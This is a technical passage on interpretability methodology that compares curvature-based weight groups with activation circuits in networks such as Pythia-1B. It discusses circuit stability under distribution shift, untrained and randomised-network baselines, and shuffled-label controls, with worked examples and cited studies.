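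This variation limits how well any weight group can match the circuits. One minus the Jaccard index obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance. For two circuits $A$ and $B$ and any fixed group $X$ of the same connections, it follows that

$$\tfrac12\big[J(A,X)+J(X,B)\big] \le \tfrac12\big[1+J(A,B)\big].$$

In Pythia-1B, the average overlap of one group with two circuits from the same band can therefore be at most about 0.74. A group reaches this limit if it is identical to one of the circuits. A group containing only the connections that two equally large circuits share would score about 0.65 with each. These limits apply to connections, and comparisons of whole components, like that of Ji and colleagues, may be less affected because two circuits can use different connections between the same components.

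The differences between circuits mattered little for the task. The researchers added the connections that appeared in only one condition to those found in all five conditions. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three samples from their condition. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

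The tests could also have missed real differences. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same test procedure found differences in both the structure and the behaviour of the circuits. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave similar results to the copying task. Neither experiment rules out very small effects or differences within a component.

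Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to the inputs and obtained a different result. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as active and passive versions of the same sentence or problems with two and three people. They then found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Their score for a circuit is its faithfulness,

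$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Rai and colleagues took 136 pairs of variants and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They estimated the noise in each circuit's score on its own variant by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the pair's two noise levels. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. These noise levels account for the choice of test prompts but not for how much the circuits would have changed with different discovery prompts, and that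 change was considerable in the copying experiment.

The clearest example is a task in which the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions moved further apart. But circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants. Sequence completion is similar to the copying task, so the two studies agree where their tasks are similar. Changing how common the words are seems to preserve the mechanism, while changing the structure of the problem often doesn't.

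Structural overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Low overlap between a weight group and a circuit is similarly hard to interpret without testing what each does.

Rai and colleagues also found that the mixture of inputs can determine what counts as a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, the circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the boxes task, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, and nearly all its connections were in at least one of the two separate circuits. If a researcher averaged curvature over the same mixture, the weights that matter for each task could all show high curvature. The weight group and the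 circuit could then agree on a combination that exists only because the dataset contains both tasks.

Some circuits vary less between samples. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for components that help a model decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" doesn't. They found circuits in four models using samples of 500 sentence pairs, and repeated the search with three random seeds. The overlap between runs ranged from 0.8 to 1.0.

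Several things could explain why this overlap is so much higher than in the copying experiment. All the sentences had the same template, and the three samples came from one pool, so some pairs may have appeared in more than one sample. Punzo and colleagues also ranked all the connections by an averaged, gradient-based score, whereas ACDC deletes connections one after another, so an early decision can affect later ones. Despite the high overlap, the circuits transferred unevenly to other tests involving people and things, so the distribution shift only partly confirmed the encouraging result from the fresh sample.

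### Two explanations for a fall in agreement

If agreement is high on one distribution and low on another, the original inputs may have produced the agreement, as in the four-input model, or the network may use a different mechanism on the new inputs. For example, a weight group computed from questions about the first box could disagree with a circuit found on questions about the eighth, even if each was correct for its own questions. The agreement score would fall in both cases.

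To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher can test whether the original circuit still does its job on the new inputs. If curvature and circuit are both measured again on those inputs, there are four possible outcomes:

| Original circuit on the new inputs | New agreement score | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| still works | high | the agreement doesn't depend on the original distribution |
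| still works | low | the original inputs produced some of the agreement |
| no longer works | high | both measurements follow the inputs, whether to a new mechanism or to new drive |
| no longer works | low | undecided |

Even a high score with a working circuit does not rule out every other explanation, because the distributions may share the property that caused the agreement. A low score with a working circuit is also ambiguous, since the new inputs might involve additional behaviours that affect curvature and ablation differently.

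The results for Pythia-1B don't clearly match any row. Ji and colleagues repeated the stack-removal test described earlier on both kinds of input, using the subspace they had located with synthetic strings. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 20.9% on synthetic strings and from 83.6% to 58.2% on ordinary text. Removing the subspace that represents the answer lowered accuracy by 26 points on synthetic strings but by only 7 on ordinary text. They reported no random-subspace controls for the ordinary text. The model seems to use part of the same mechanism on ordinary text but to rely on it less.

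Other measurements suggest that components function differently on the two kinds of input. When the researchers mean-ablated the eight first-layer heads together, the model's preference for the right bracket fell by 3.9% on synthetic strings and by 12.8% on ordinary text. They also made small random changes to a later head's weights and kept only the part of the resulting output change that lay in the answer subspace. This part reproduced 67% of the effect on synthetic strings but only 5% on ordinary text.

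The shift also changed what the scores measure. Both the LLC estimate and the ablation effect used the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, so they included changes in whether the model expects a bracket at all. For 18 components, Ji and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates using only the model's choice among closing brackets. The estimate for a typical component fell to 68% of its previous value on synthetic strings and to 0.06% on ordinary text.

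This is probably because the model is already nearly certain which type of bracket comes next in ordinary text, so small changes to its weights hardly affect that choice. Almost all of the curvature on ordinary text comes from other parts of the prediction. The correlations of 0.64 and 0.16 therefore compare the two methods on partly different behaviours, so we can't attribute the drop to the loss of an artefact alone.

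A smaller shift in the inputs would be easier to interpret. The word-frequency experiment is a useful precedent because it changed the input statistics while separate tests indicated that the computation stayed the same. For brackets, researchers could vary how often each type occurs, how deeply the brackets nest or the kind of text around them, and check after each change that removing the stack subspace still impairs the model by the same amount. If agreement fell while that effect stayed constant, a change of mechanism would be a much less plausible explanation.

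## Untrained and randomised networks as baselines

An untrained baseline repeats the whole comparison, including curvature and ablation, with the same inputs and architecture but random weights. This network has no learned mechanism, so any agreement it shows must come from the data, the architecture or the scoring. Researchers should therefore compare a trained network's score with this baseline, not with zero. A correlation of 0.64 is weak evidence of a learned mechanism if random networks reach 0.6, and much stronger evidence if they stay near 0.1.

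### Origin and logic of the control

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), alongside a test with randomised labels. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the classifier learned. Some methods passed, but others still outlined the object much as before, as a simple edge detector would.

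In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and, without correcting for the large number of separate tests, found apparent activity in its brain. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a stated alternative.

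For an agreement score, the natural alternative is that training makes no difference. Let $s$ be the trained network's score and $s_1,\dots,s_B$ the scores of $B$ random networks on the same inputs. Then

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B+1}$$

is the p-value. With 19 random networks it can't fall below 0.05, and with 99 it can't fall below 0.01. Each network counts as one observation, so the test avoids the weakness of shuffling components, which treats the components of one network as interchangeable.

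In the one-layer model with four correlated inputs, the weight groups match the contribution groups for any weights. The baseline would reveal this, because random networks would have an adjusted Rand index of 1, just like a trained one. It would also reveal the near-identity between the gain Fisher and a small ablation, because the Taylor expansion behind that near-identity holds for any weights.

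A small p-value means that training raised the agreement, but it doesn't show what training changed. Training builds mechanisms and also alters the drive on each component. An untrained network lacks both effects, so comparing against it can't separate them. Subtracting the baseline from the trained score doesn't isolate the mechanism either, because training can replace the structure that produced agreement in the random network with something else.

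### Steep and flat directions at random weights

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, extended their earlier result that random networks have a few very steep directions and many nearly flat ones. For a network with $C$ linear outputs and hidden layers of width proportional to $M$, a large sample of inputs gives

$$\text{mean eigenvalue} \approx \kappa_1\frac{C}{M}, \qquad \text{largest eigenvalue} \approx \alpha\,\kappa_2\,M .$$

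The constant $\alpha$ depends on the relative widths of the layers, while $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ depend mainly on the activation function, the depth and the variances of the random weights and biases. Doubling the width halves the mean eigenvalue and doubles the largest one.

The network has one of these very large eigenvalues for each of its $C$ outputs. It has roughly $\alpha M^2$ weights, so its eigenvalues add up to about $\alpha\kappa_1 CM$, and the $C$ largest account for a share $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$ of that total. Karakida and colleagues drew 100 random networks with ten outputs and about 82,000 weights each. The eigenvalues formed two clusters, and removing the ten largest from each network eliminated the upper cluster.

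The theory also identifies each steep direction as the gradient of one output, averaged over the inputs. In a very wide network, moving the weights along this direction shifts that output by almost the same amount on every input. The loss is steep along this direction even though it doesn't distinguish one input from another. Subtracting each output's average over the inputs, as batch normalisation in the last layer does, removes these directions. A researcher who finds steep weight groups in a trained network could check whether they remain after the same subtraction.

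These results assume fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, and inputs with independent Gaussian entries. The network must also have biases or an activation function with a nonzero average output. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the steep directions come from the architecture, not from the correlations discussed earlier. Each layer's block of the Fisher matrix has the same kind of spectrum, which matters because researchers usually define weight groups within a layer.

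The theory doesn't cover transformers, and it holds the number of outputs fixed as the width grows, whereas Pythia-1B has many more possible next tokens than units in any layer. Only a modest conclusion carries over, which is that the presence of a steep group, such as the top tenth of a layer's directions, is not evidence of learning, since random networks have steep directions too. Which weights make up the group, and whether they match a circuit, might still be evidence.

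### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Activation-based methods also find structure in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the released checkpoint from before training. They made the other two by redrawing each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix, but in one of them they kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

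Another baseline kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh Gaussian noise every time the token appeared, so it had the learned mechanisms but no consistent input for them to work on.

The autoencoders learned from 100 million tokens of ordinary text and described each activation with 32 directions. For 100 directions per autoencoder, a language model with 70 billion weights read examples of text on which the direction was active and wrote an explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the direction. The score is the probability that the model ranks an example whose highlighted tokens activated the direction above one whose tokens did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

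In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version given noise as input scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations followed a broadly similar pattern. One would expect these results if the metrics mainly detect structure in the text. The comparison is imperfect, however, because noise is also very different from anything a trained model has processed before.

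The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models, such as the one with 70 million weights. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference, and that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case, because each word or concept is rare and a rare pattern in text often has a meaning, whereas a useful concept in chess need not be rare.

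Two simple models suggest how a random network could produce such results. Suppose an input is a mixture of a few active features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where most entries of $z$ are close to zero. After multiplication by any weight matrix,

$$Wx = WDz + W\,\text{noise},$$

which is again a mixture of the same few features, only in different directions. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in the data. In the second model, the researchers passed inputs through a random two-layer network and measured how sparsely an autoencoder could describe the outputs. Outputs from structured inputs were only slightly sparser than outputs from Gaussian noise. The architecture therefore seems to create some of the structure itself, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

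The trained and random models did differ in how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models most directions responded to one token or a few, and this didn't change with depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

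The study's evidence on agreement with activation circuits is by analogy, because it uses sparse autoencoders, which are trained without intervening on the network. The closest counterpart to the shared-data confound would be a pattern that curvature and an autoencoder both pick out because a single token is common in the text.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues randomised the concepts instead of the network. An ICLR 2025 paper had reported that categories form polytopes (shapes with flat sides) in a language model's representation space, and that hierarchical relations between concepts appear as right angles. Golechha and colleagues found the same polytopes for random concepts, and the same right angles for random concepts and even for concepts with opposite meanings. They attribute this to whitening in a space with many dimensions,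 which makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. For example, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Whitening is also one way to remove input correlations from a comparison of weight groups and circuits, so it needs its own baseline. This control can be run without a new network by replacing the circuit with random sets of components, each with the same number of heads and MLPs from the same layers. If the random sets overlap with the weight group as much as the circuit does, the overlap reflects the components' types and layers.

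### Pythia-1B before training

Ji and colleagues trained linear probes to read properties of bracket strings from the activations entering Pythia-1B's third layer, at several points in the model's training, starting from initialisation. On strings with two types of bracket, a probe for nesting depth already had an $R^2$ of 0.864 at initialisation, so it explained 86.4% of the variance on new strings. A probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket had an $R^2$ of only 0.034 at initialisation, which rose to 0.558 by step 2,000 and 0.684 by the end of training.

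Depth is probably easy to decode because it is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A random attention head spreads its attention fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so its output roughly averages them and carries information about that difference. Finding the last unmatched opener requires knowing which brackets have already been closed, which depends on their order, and averaging loses that order. Someone who probed only the trained model might have credited training with both results.

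The baseline also depends on details of the task. On strings with four types of bracket, the distance probe scored 0.226 before training, 0.637 at step 2,000 and 0.589 at the end. The model learned something in this case too, but the untrained score was more than a third of the final one.

The correlation between curvature and ablation at step 0 would be the most useful figure for the central question. Ji and colleagues measured both on the untrained model, but they excluded step 0 and five other checkpoints from their statistics, and they do not report a step 0 equivalent of the final model's correlation of 0.64.

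The Fisher traces listed for 33 components before and after training show how much of the trained ranking was already present before training. Both sets of traces come from the bracket strings. The rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from the listed values, is 0.76 across all 33 components, 0.52 among the 12 MLPs and only 0.16 among the 21 heads.

Most of the 0.76 correlation comes from the difference between MLPs and heads. Every MLP in the list has a larger trace than every head at both checkpoints, as one might expect given that it has many more weights. This alone would produce a correlation of about 0.69 if the order within each type were random. Among heads, training almost erased the initial order. Before training, all eight first-layer heads had traces between 0.162 and 0.251, while no later head exceeded 0.121. After training, the ranges for first-layer and later heads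 overlapped almost completely.

Ablation effects in a random network might show the same pattern, because an early component feeds more later components than a late one does. The untrained model would then have a positive agreement score from size and depth alone. We can limit how much size contributes in the full model. If both measures ranked all 16 MLPs above all 128 heads, but in random order within each type, the expected correlation would be 0.30. In the trained model, Ji and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 among heads alone and 0.80 among MLPs alone, so size differences between the two types can't explain the whole result, though depth might still explain part of it.

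### Ways to randomise a network

The result of an untrained baseline depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. Each method keeps some properties of the trained network and removes others.

| Random network | Properties kept | Properties lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | architecture | the size of the trained weights and everything learned |
| Gaussian weights with matched mean and variance | also the approximate norm of each matrix | unusually large weights, singular values, links between layers |
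| The same, with trained token vectors | also learned similarities between tokens | mechanisms in the layers between |
| Entries shuffled within each matrix | every individual value, hence the exact norm | row and column structure, most of the singular values' pattern |
| Random singular vectors with trained singular values | exact norm and singular values | the directions each layer reads from and writes to |

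Fresh initialisation is the easiest baseline to interpret because the network started that way, but trained weights often differ greatly in size from initial ones. Heap and colleagues found that their matched-variance networks resembled the trained models more closely than the initial checkpoint did, particularly in the size of the autoencoder's activations in larger models. They suggest that weight norms are responsible. If so, researchers who compare a trained network only with a fresh initialisation could mistake a change in weight size for a learned mechanism.

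Shuffling the entries of a matrix keeps its norm but can change its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. For example, the first matrix below has singular values $\sqrt2$ and 0, but the second, with the same four entries, has two singular values of 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first layer would pass on a single direction of its input, whereas the second would pass on everything. A researcher must also shuffle individual entries rather than whole units, because reordering the hidden units and making the matching change in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged.

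Keeping the singular values is the strictest option in the table. A trained matrix can be written as $V = USR^\top$, with the singular values in $S$, and this option replaces $U$ and $R$ with random rotations. In the two-layer linear model, the Fisher matrix of the first layer is $\Sigma\otimes V^\top V$, and the eigenvalues of $V^\top V$ are the squared singular values. The randomised network therefore has the same Fisher spectrum as the trained one, but its steep directions involve different hidden units. If its weight groups still match its ablation groups as well as the trained network's do, the agreement doesn't depend on which units training connected. The exact equality of the spectra doesn't extend to deep nonlinear networks.

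A randomised network that keeps its trained token vectors is only partly untrained, because those vectors are learned. But they also determine many of the statistics of the first layer's input. Comparing versions with and without the trained vectors separates the effect of the text as the model encodes it from the effect of token counts and order alone.

### Whether random networks are a fair comparison

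One objection to random baselines is that random networks can perform useful computations. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only a transformer's embeddings, leaving its other weights random, and found that it could still learn algorithmic tasks. If a random network contains computations that suitable inputs can use, two methods might agree on it because both have found the same computation. Heap and colleagues similarly note of their own results that a random network that preserves sparse structure is performing a basic computation, which an autoencoder may be describing correctly.

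This objection changes how to interpret a high baseline, but the baseline is still useful. In a random network, the two methods could agree because both correctly identify the components on which the output depends. That agreement still can't be evidence that training produced a mechanism, which is usually what researchers want to claim about a trained model. Zhong and Andreas fitted embeddings to their transformers' random weights. Heap and colleagues used trained token vectors that were not fitted to the random weights, so there is less reason to expect useful algorithms in their networks.

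A second objection is that a low baseline can be an artefact. An untrained language model gives almost the same probability to every token, and that changes the scale of its Fisher matrix. For a classifier with output probabilities $g_k$, Karakida and colleagues show that the mean eigenvalue is proportional to the average over inputs of

$$1-\sum_k g_k^2 .$$

With equal probabilities for Pythia's 50,304 tokens, this factor is almost exactly 1. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the factor drops to about 0.02. Other things being equal, near-uniform predictions therefore increase the average curvature but spread it across a huge number of output directions, while confident predictions reduce it and concentrate it in fewer directions. For example, in an experiment on a two-class network, the largest Fisher eigenvalue approached zero as training made the predictions more certain,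 but the largest eigenvalue did not change in the version of the matrix that ignores the output probabilities.

The units of the weights also matter. Ji and colleagues computed Fisher traces for seven components of Pythia-1B in two ways, moving the weights in proportion to either the final size of each weight matrix or its size at the current checkpoint. The two agree at the end of training by construction.

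| Component | Untrained, final units | Untrained, current units | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 1 | 5.894 | 0.357 | 0.191 |
| MLP, layer 3 | 2.801 | 0.125 | 0.506 |
| MLP, layer 12 | 1.072 | 0.028 | 0.161 |
| First head, layer 1 | 0.167 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| Third head, layer 1 | 0.173 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Fifth head, layer 8 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| Second head, layer 15 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.050 |

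When measured in final units, training lowered the trace of five components and barely changed the other two, but in current units it raised the trace of six out of seven. Comparing the sizes of curvature scores in trained and untrained networks is therefore unreliable. Another problem with final units is that information from the trained weights enters the untrained baseline, including the traces used to calculate the correlation of 0.76 above.

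Rank correlations within each network avoid only part of this problem. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, but the units can differ between matrices, and an LLC estimate at a fixed setting might mostly measure the total steepness in one network and the number of directions in the other.

Circuits are harder still to compare, because an untrained model can't do the task and the denominator of the faithfulness score is therefore close to zero. Ji and colleagues report their earliest circuit search at step 1,000, when they needed 24 components to reach their 80% threshold, compared with 13 at the end of training. For a network with random weights, the practical alternative is to rank components by how much removing them changes the predictions, and to score the trained network the same way.

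Those changes may be tiny in an untrained network, so sampling noise can hide real agreement. Researchers can check for this by repeating each measurement on a fresh sample. If curvature scores from two samples have a correlation of $r_c$ and ablation effects have a correlation of $r_a$, and the errors are independent, then ordinary correlations satisfy

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_c\,r_a}.$$

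Low agreement in a random network is informative only if that network's curvature and activation scores are each repeatable. If each set of scores has a correlation of 0.5 with a repeat of itself, even perfect agreement between the two would appear as 0.5. A low baseline is more convincing if it stays low when the random weights are given the same norms or singular values as the trained weights, because a difference in weight size is then a less likely explanation.

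## What shuffled labels can and cannot show

A shuffled-label control can mean shuffling the labels of the examples used to measure an already trained network, or shuffling the training labels and training a new network. Shuffling at measurement time often changes nothing, because many of the scores don't use labels, and it can mislead when they do. Retraining is more informative, although a network trained on random labels still learns something.

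### Labels in the curvature matrices

Let $f(x)$ be the network's logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into a vector of probabilities $p$. Let $J_n$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights on example $n$, and let $e_{y_n}$ be a vector with a 1 for the observed label and 0 elsewhere. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

$$H = \sum_n J_n^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top\big)J_n \;+\; \sum_{n,k}\big(p_{nk}-[k=y_n]\big)\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_n),$$

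where $[k=y_n]$ is 1 if $k$ is the observed label and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the logits themselves. As Kunstner and colleagues explain, it is identical to the model Fisher for this loss, and it contains no observed labels. Shuffling the labels therefore leaves both matrices exactly as they were, along with any weight groups computed from them. Reporting that such groups "survived" the shuffle would be reporting an identity.

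The observed label appears only in the second sum, where it is multiplied by the second derivatives of the logits. Suppose a two-layer network has the single logit $z = uvx$, with $x=1$, $u=2$ and $v=1$, so it gives class 1 a probability of 0.88. The Hessian entry linking $u$ and $v$ is 0.09 if the observed label is class 1 and 1.09 if it is class 0. The diagonal entries don't depend on the label, because the logit is linear in each weight separately.

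This matters because researchers usually define weight groups within a layer. In a simple feedforward network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the logits are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. The second sum therefore contributes nothing within a layer, so shuffling the labels does not change groups defined there, even with the full Hessian. Transformers have other nonlinearities, so shuffling the labels can change their groups somewhat.

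The empirical Fisher uses the observed labels directly:

$$\tilde F = \sum_n J_n^\top (p_n-e_{y_n})(p_n-e_{y_n})^\top J_n .$$

The empirical Fisher weights each example by the square of the model's error on it. Kunstner and colleagues show that if the model fits every example perfectly, the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the model Fisher approaches the Hessian. The two match if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data to recover it, which they think is unlikely for large networks. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that these conditions hold. In their logistic regression examples, the models that couldn't represent the true distribution classified at least 85% of points correctly, compared with 73% for the one that could. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), Martens, one of the inventors of K-FAC, also considers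 the empirical Fisher much less useful as a curvature matrix than the model Fisher.

### Labels in the circuit scores

Circuit metrics also differ in whether they need labels. The KL divergence between a model's predictions before and after an ablation needs none. The rise in cross-entropy requires knowing the correct answer, as does the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one.

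A linear two-class model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows what shuffling does to each score. Half of the examples use only $a$ and half use only $b$, with an input of size 1. The model classifies them all correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the examples that use $a$ and 0.6 on those that use $b$. Shuffling makes half of the labels wrong. Each number in the table is an average over the examples that use the given weight.

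| Score | $a$, true labels | $b$, true labels | $a$, shuffled | $b$, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Fisher (here equal to the Hessian) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence after zero-ablation | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Fall in logit difference after zero-ablation | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in cross-entropy after zero-ablation | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.51 | −0.02 |

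With true labels, the empirical Fisher ranks $b$ above $a$, while the KL divergence ranks $a$ above $b$. After the shuffle, both rank $a$ first, although the network and its inputs are unchanged. This happens because, when the model gives one class a probability of $p$, the model Fisher weights the example by $p(1-p)$, but the empirical Fisher with random labels weights it by $\tfrac12 - p(1-p)$ on average, which reverses the order of examples by weight.

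The logit difference falls to zero because a wrong label flips the sign of the effect, and effects of opposite sign cancel. The cross-entropy scores become negative because ablation makes the model less confident in answers that are now often wrong. None of these changes is evidence about whether a component implements the rule the network learned.

Shuffling the labels also makes LLC estimates that use the ordinary loss hard to interpret. The trained weights are not near a minimum of the loss on the shuffled labels, so random changes to them may lower that loss and make the estimate negative. Shuffling does not affect an LLC based on the distance from the trained model's outputs.

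Shuffling the labels in the Pythia-1B comparison would change neither the curvature scores nor the ablation scores, because Ji and colleagues measured both by the KL divergence from the model's own predictions. The observed tokens mattered only for choosing which positions to score. A shuffled-label test in a language model would also need to shuffle only the prediction targets. Each token is the target at one position and part of the input at later ones, so shuffling the text itself would change the inputs.

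Shuffling labels at measurement time is still useful for checking software. Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher instead of the model Fisher. If a supposedly label-free curvature score changes when the labels are shuffled and the random seed is kept the same, the program is probably using the wrong matrix. Using the model Fisher need not take more computation, since drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of it.

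### Retraining on random labels

Retraining on shuffled labels keeps the inputs, the architecture and the training procedure but destroys the rule connecting inputs to labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the method well known in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, where they used it to study why large networks perform well on new data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with either the true labels or random ones. A small version of the Inception network matched the training labels for 100% of images in both cases, but its accuracy on new images was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger version reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning.

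Training on random labels still leaves traces of the images' structure in the weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a discussion of the generalisation puzzle, describes the random-label case as one in which there is nothing to learn, but that is true only of the relation between images and labels.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved this for the first layer, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$ and that the initial weights have no preferred direction. After training, the weight vector $w$ of a random first-layer unit has mean zero, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$ is aligned with $\Sigma_x$. When the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_x$ are all different, this means that every eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$ is also an eigenvector of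 $\Sigma_w$.

The proof uses symmetry. Flipping the inputs along one eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$ doesn't change their distribution, and random labels are independent of the inputs, so the joint distribution of inputs and labels doesn't change either. The distribution of trained weights must therefore stay the same when we flip the weights along that eigenvector. This flip reverses the sign of the covariance between the weights along that eigenvector and along any other, so the covariance must be zero. True labels can break the symmetry because they may depend on an input's sign along the eigenvector.

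The earlier model with four correlated inputs shows the alignment in numbers. Suppose we train it by gradient descent on so many examples with random labels that the labels average out. Each step then multiplies the weights by $I-\alpha\Sigma$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the initial weights are independent with variance 1, their covariance after $t$ steps is

$$\Sigma_w = (I-\alpha\Sigma)^{2t}.$$

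With $\alpha=0.1$ and $t=10$, weights 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.96, weights 3 and 4 have a correlation of −0.94, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. Training has produced the grouping {1,2}, {3,4} in the weights, although there was no rule to learn.

An untrained baseline would miss this effect because its weights are not yet aligned with anything. A network trained on random labels is a stricter comparison because training changes its weights in some of the same ways in response to the inputs, but without the rule that relates inputs to labels.

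In a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10, Maennel and colleagues found that the first-layer filters stayed closely aligned with the image patches throughout training, whether the labels were real or random. They suggest that small patches, such as 3×3 pixels, are almost independent of the label. The activation factor of the first layer's Fisher matrix is computed from the same patches, so a match between steep directions and filter directions in that layer is weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise anything.

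Maennel and colleagues also tested whether training on random labels helps a network learn real ones. They trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images with real labels. In many settings, these networks learned the real labels faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the researchers restored the weights to their initial size. In a small network, drawing new first-layer filters from a Gaussian with the learned covariance reproduced almost all of the gain. The researchers then built filters for three layers, one after another, from the covariance of each layer's inputs, without training on random labels. After 1,000 steps on real labels, training accuracy was 68% with these filters and 58% without them, and test accuracy was 56% with them and 53% without.

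In some settings, random labels made units in later layers so specialised that they responded to very few new images, and learning the real labels became slower. After retraining, agreement between weight groups and circuits could therefore persist in early layers, which reflect the inputs, but change in later ones, which reflect the memorised labels, so researchers should report the score by layer.

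### How to read agreement after retraining

If weight groups and circuits still agree in a network trained on random labels, the mechanism for the true task can't be the cause, because the network never learned it. The agreement could still reflect a real mechanism, though. The network classifies its training images by memorising them, and both methods might correctly find the components that do this.

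Measuring the network on new images from the same distribution would make retrieval of particular training examples a less likely explanation for any remaining agreement, because the network has no stored labels for those images. Scores that need a correct answer are not useful on these images, since the network's accuracy on them is at chance, but the model Fisher and the KL divergence still work.

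Lower agreement after retraining on shuffled labels is some evidence that the true rule contributed to the original score. It isn't conclusive, because agreement may also fall if memorisation is spread over too many components to produce a stable circuit. Training on random labels can also change the size of the weights, which affects curvature. Matching the training settings is not always possible either. Zhang and colleagues found that the AlexNet architecture could fit random labels, but not when they penalised large weights.

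Retraining on random labels is practical for small models and image classifiers, but for a large language model it would mean repeating pretraining with random targets. The earlier sections' comparisons of weight groups with circuits all used networks trained on true labels, so the evidence about random labels comes from related methods.

### The label-randomisation test for saliency maps

The closest precedent is the label test that Adebayo and colleagues ran alongside the weight randomisation described earlier. They shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of its training images. They drew saliency maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on true labels, then compared the two maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the pixel values.

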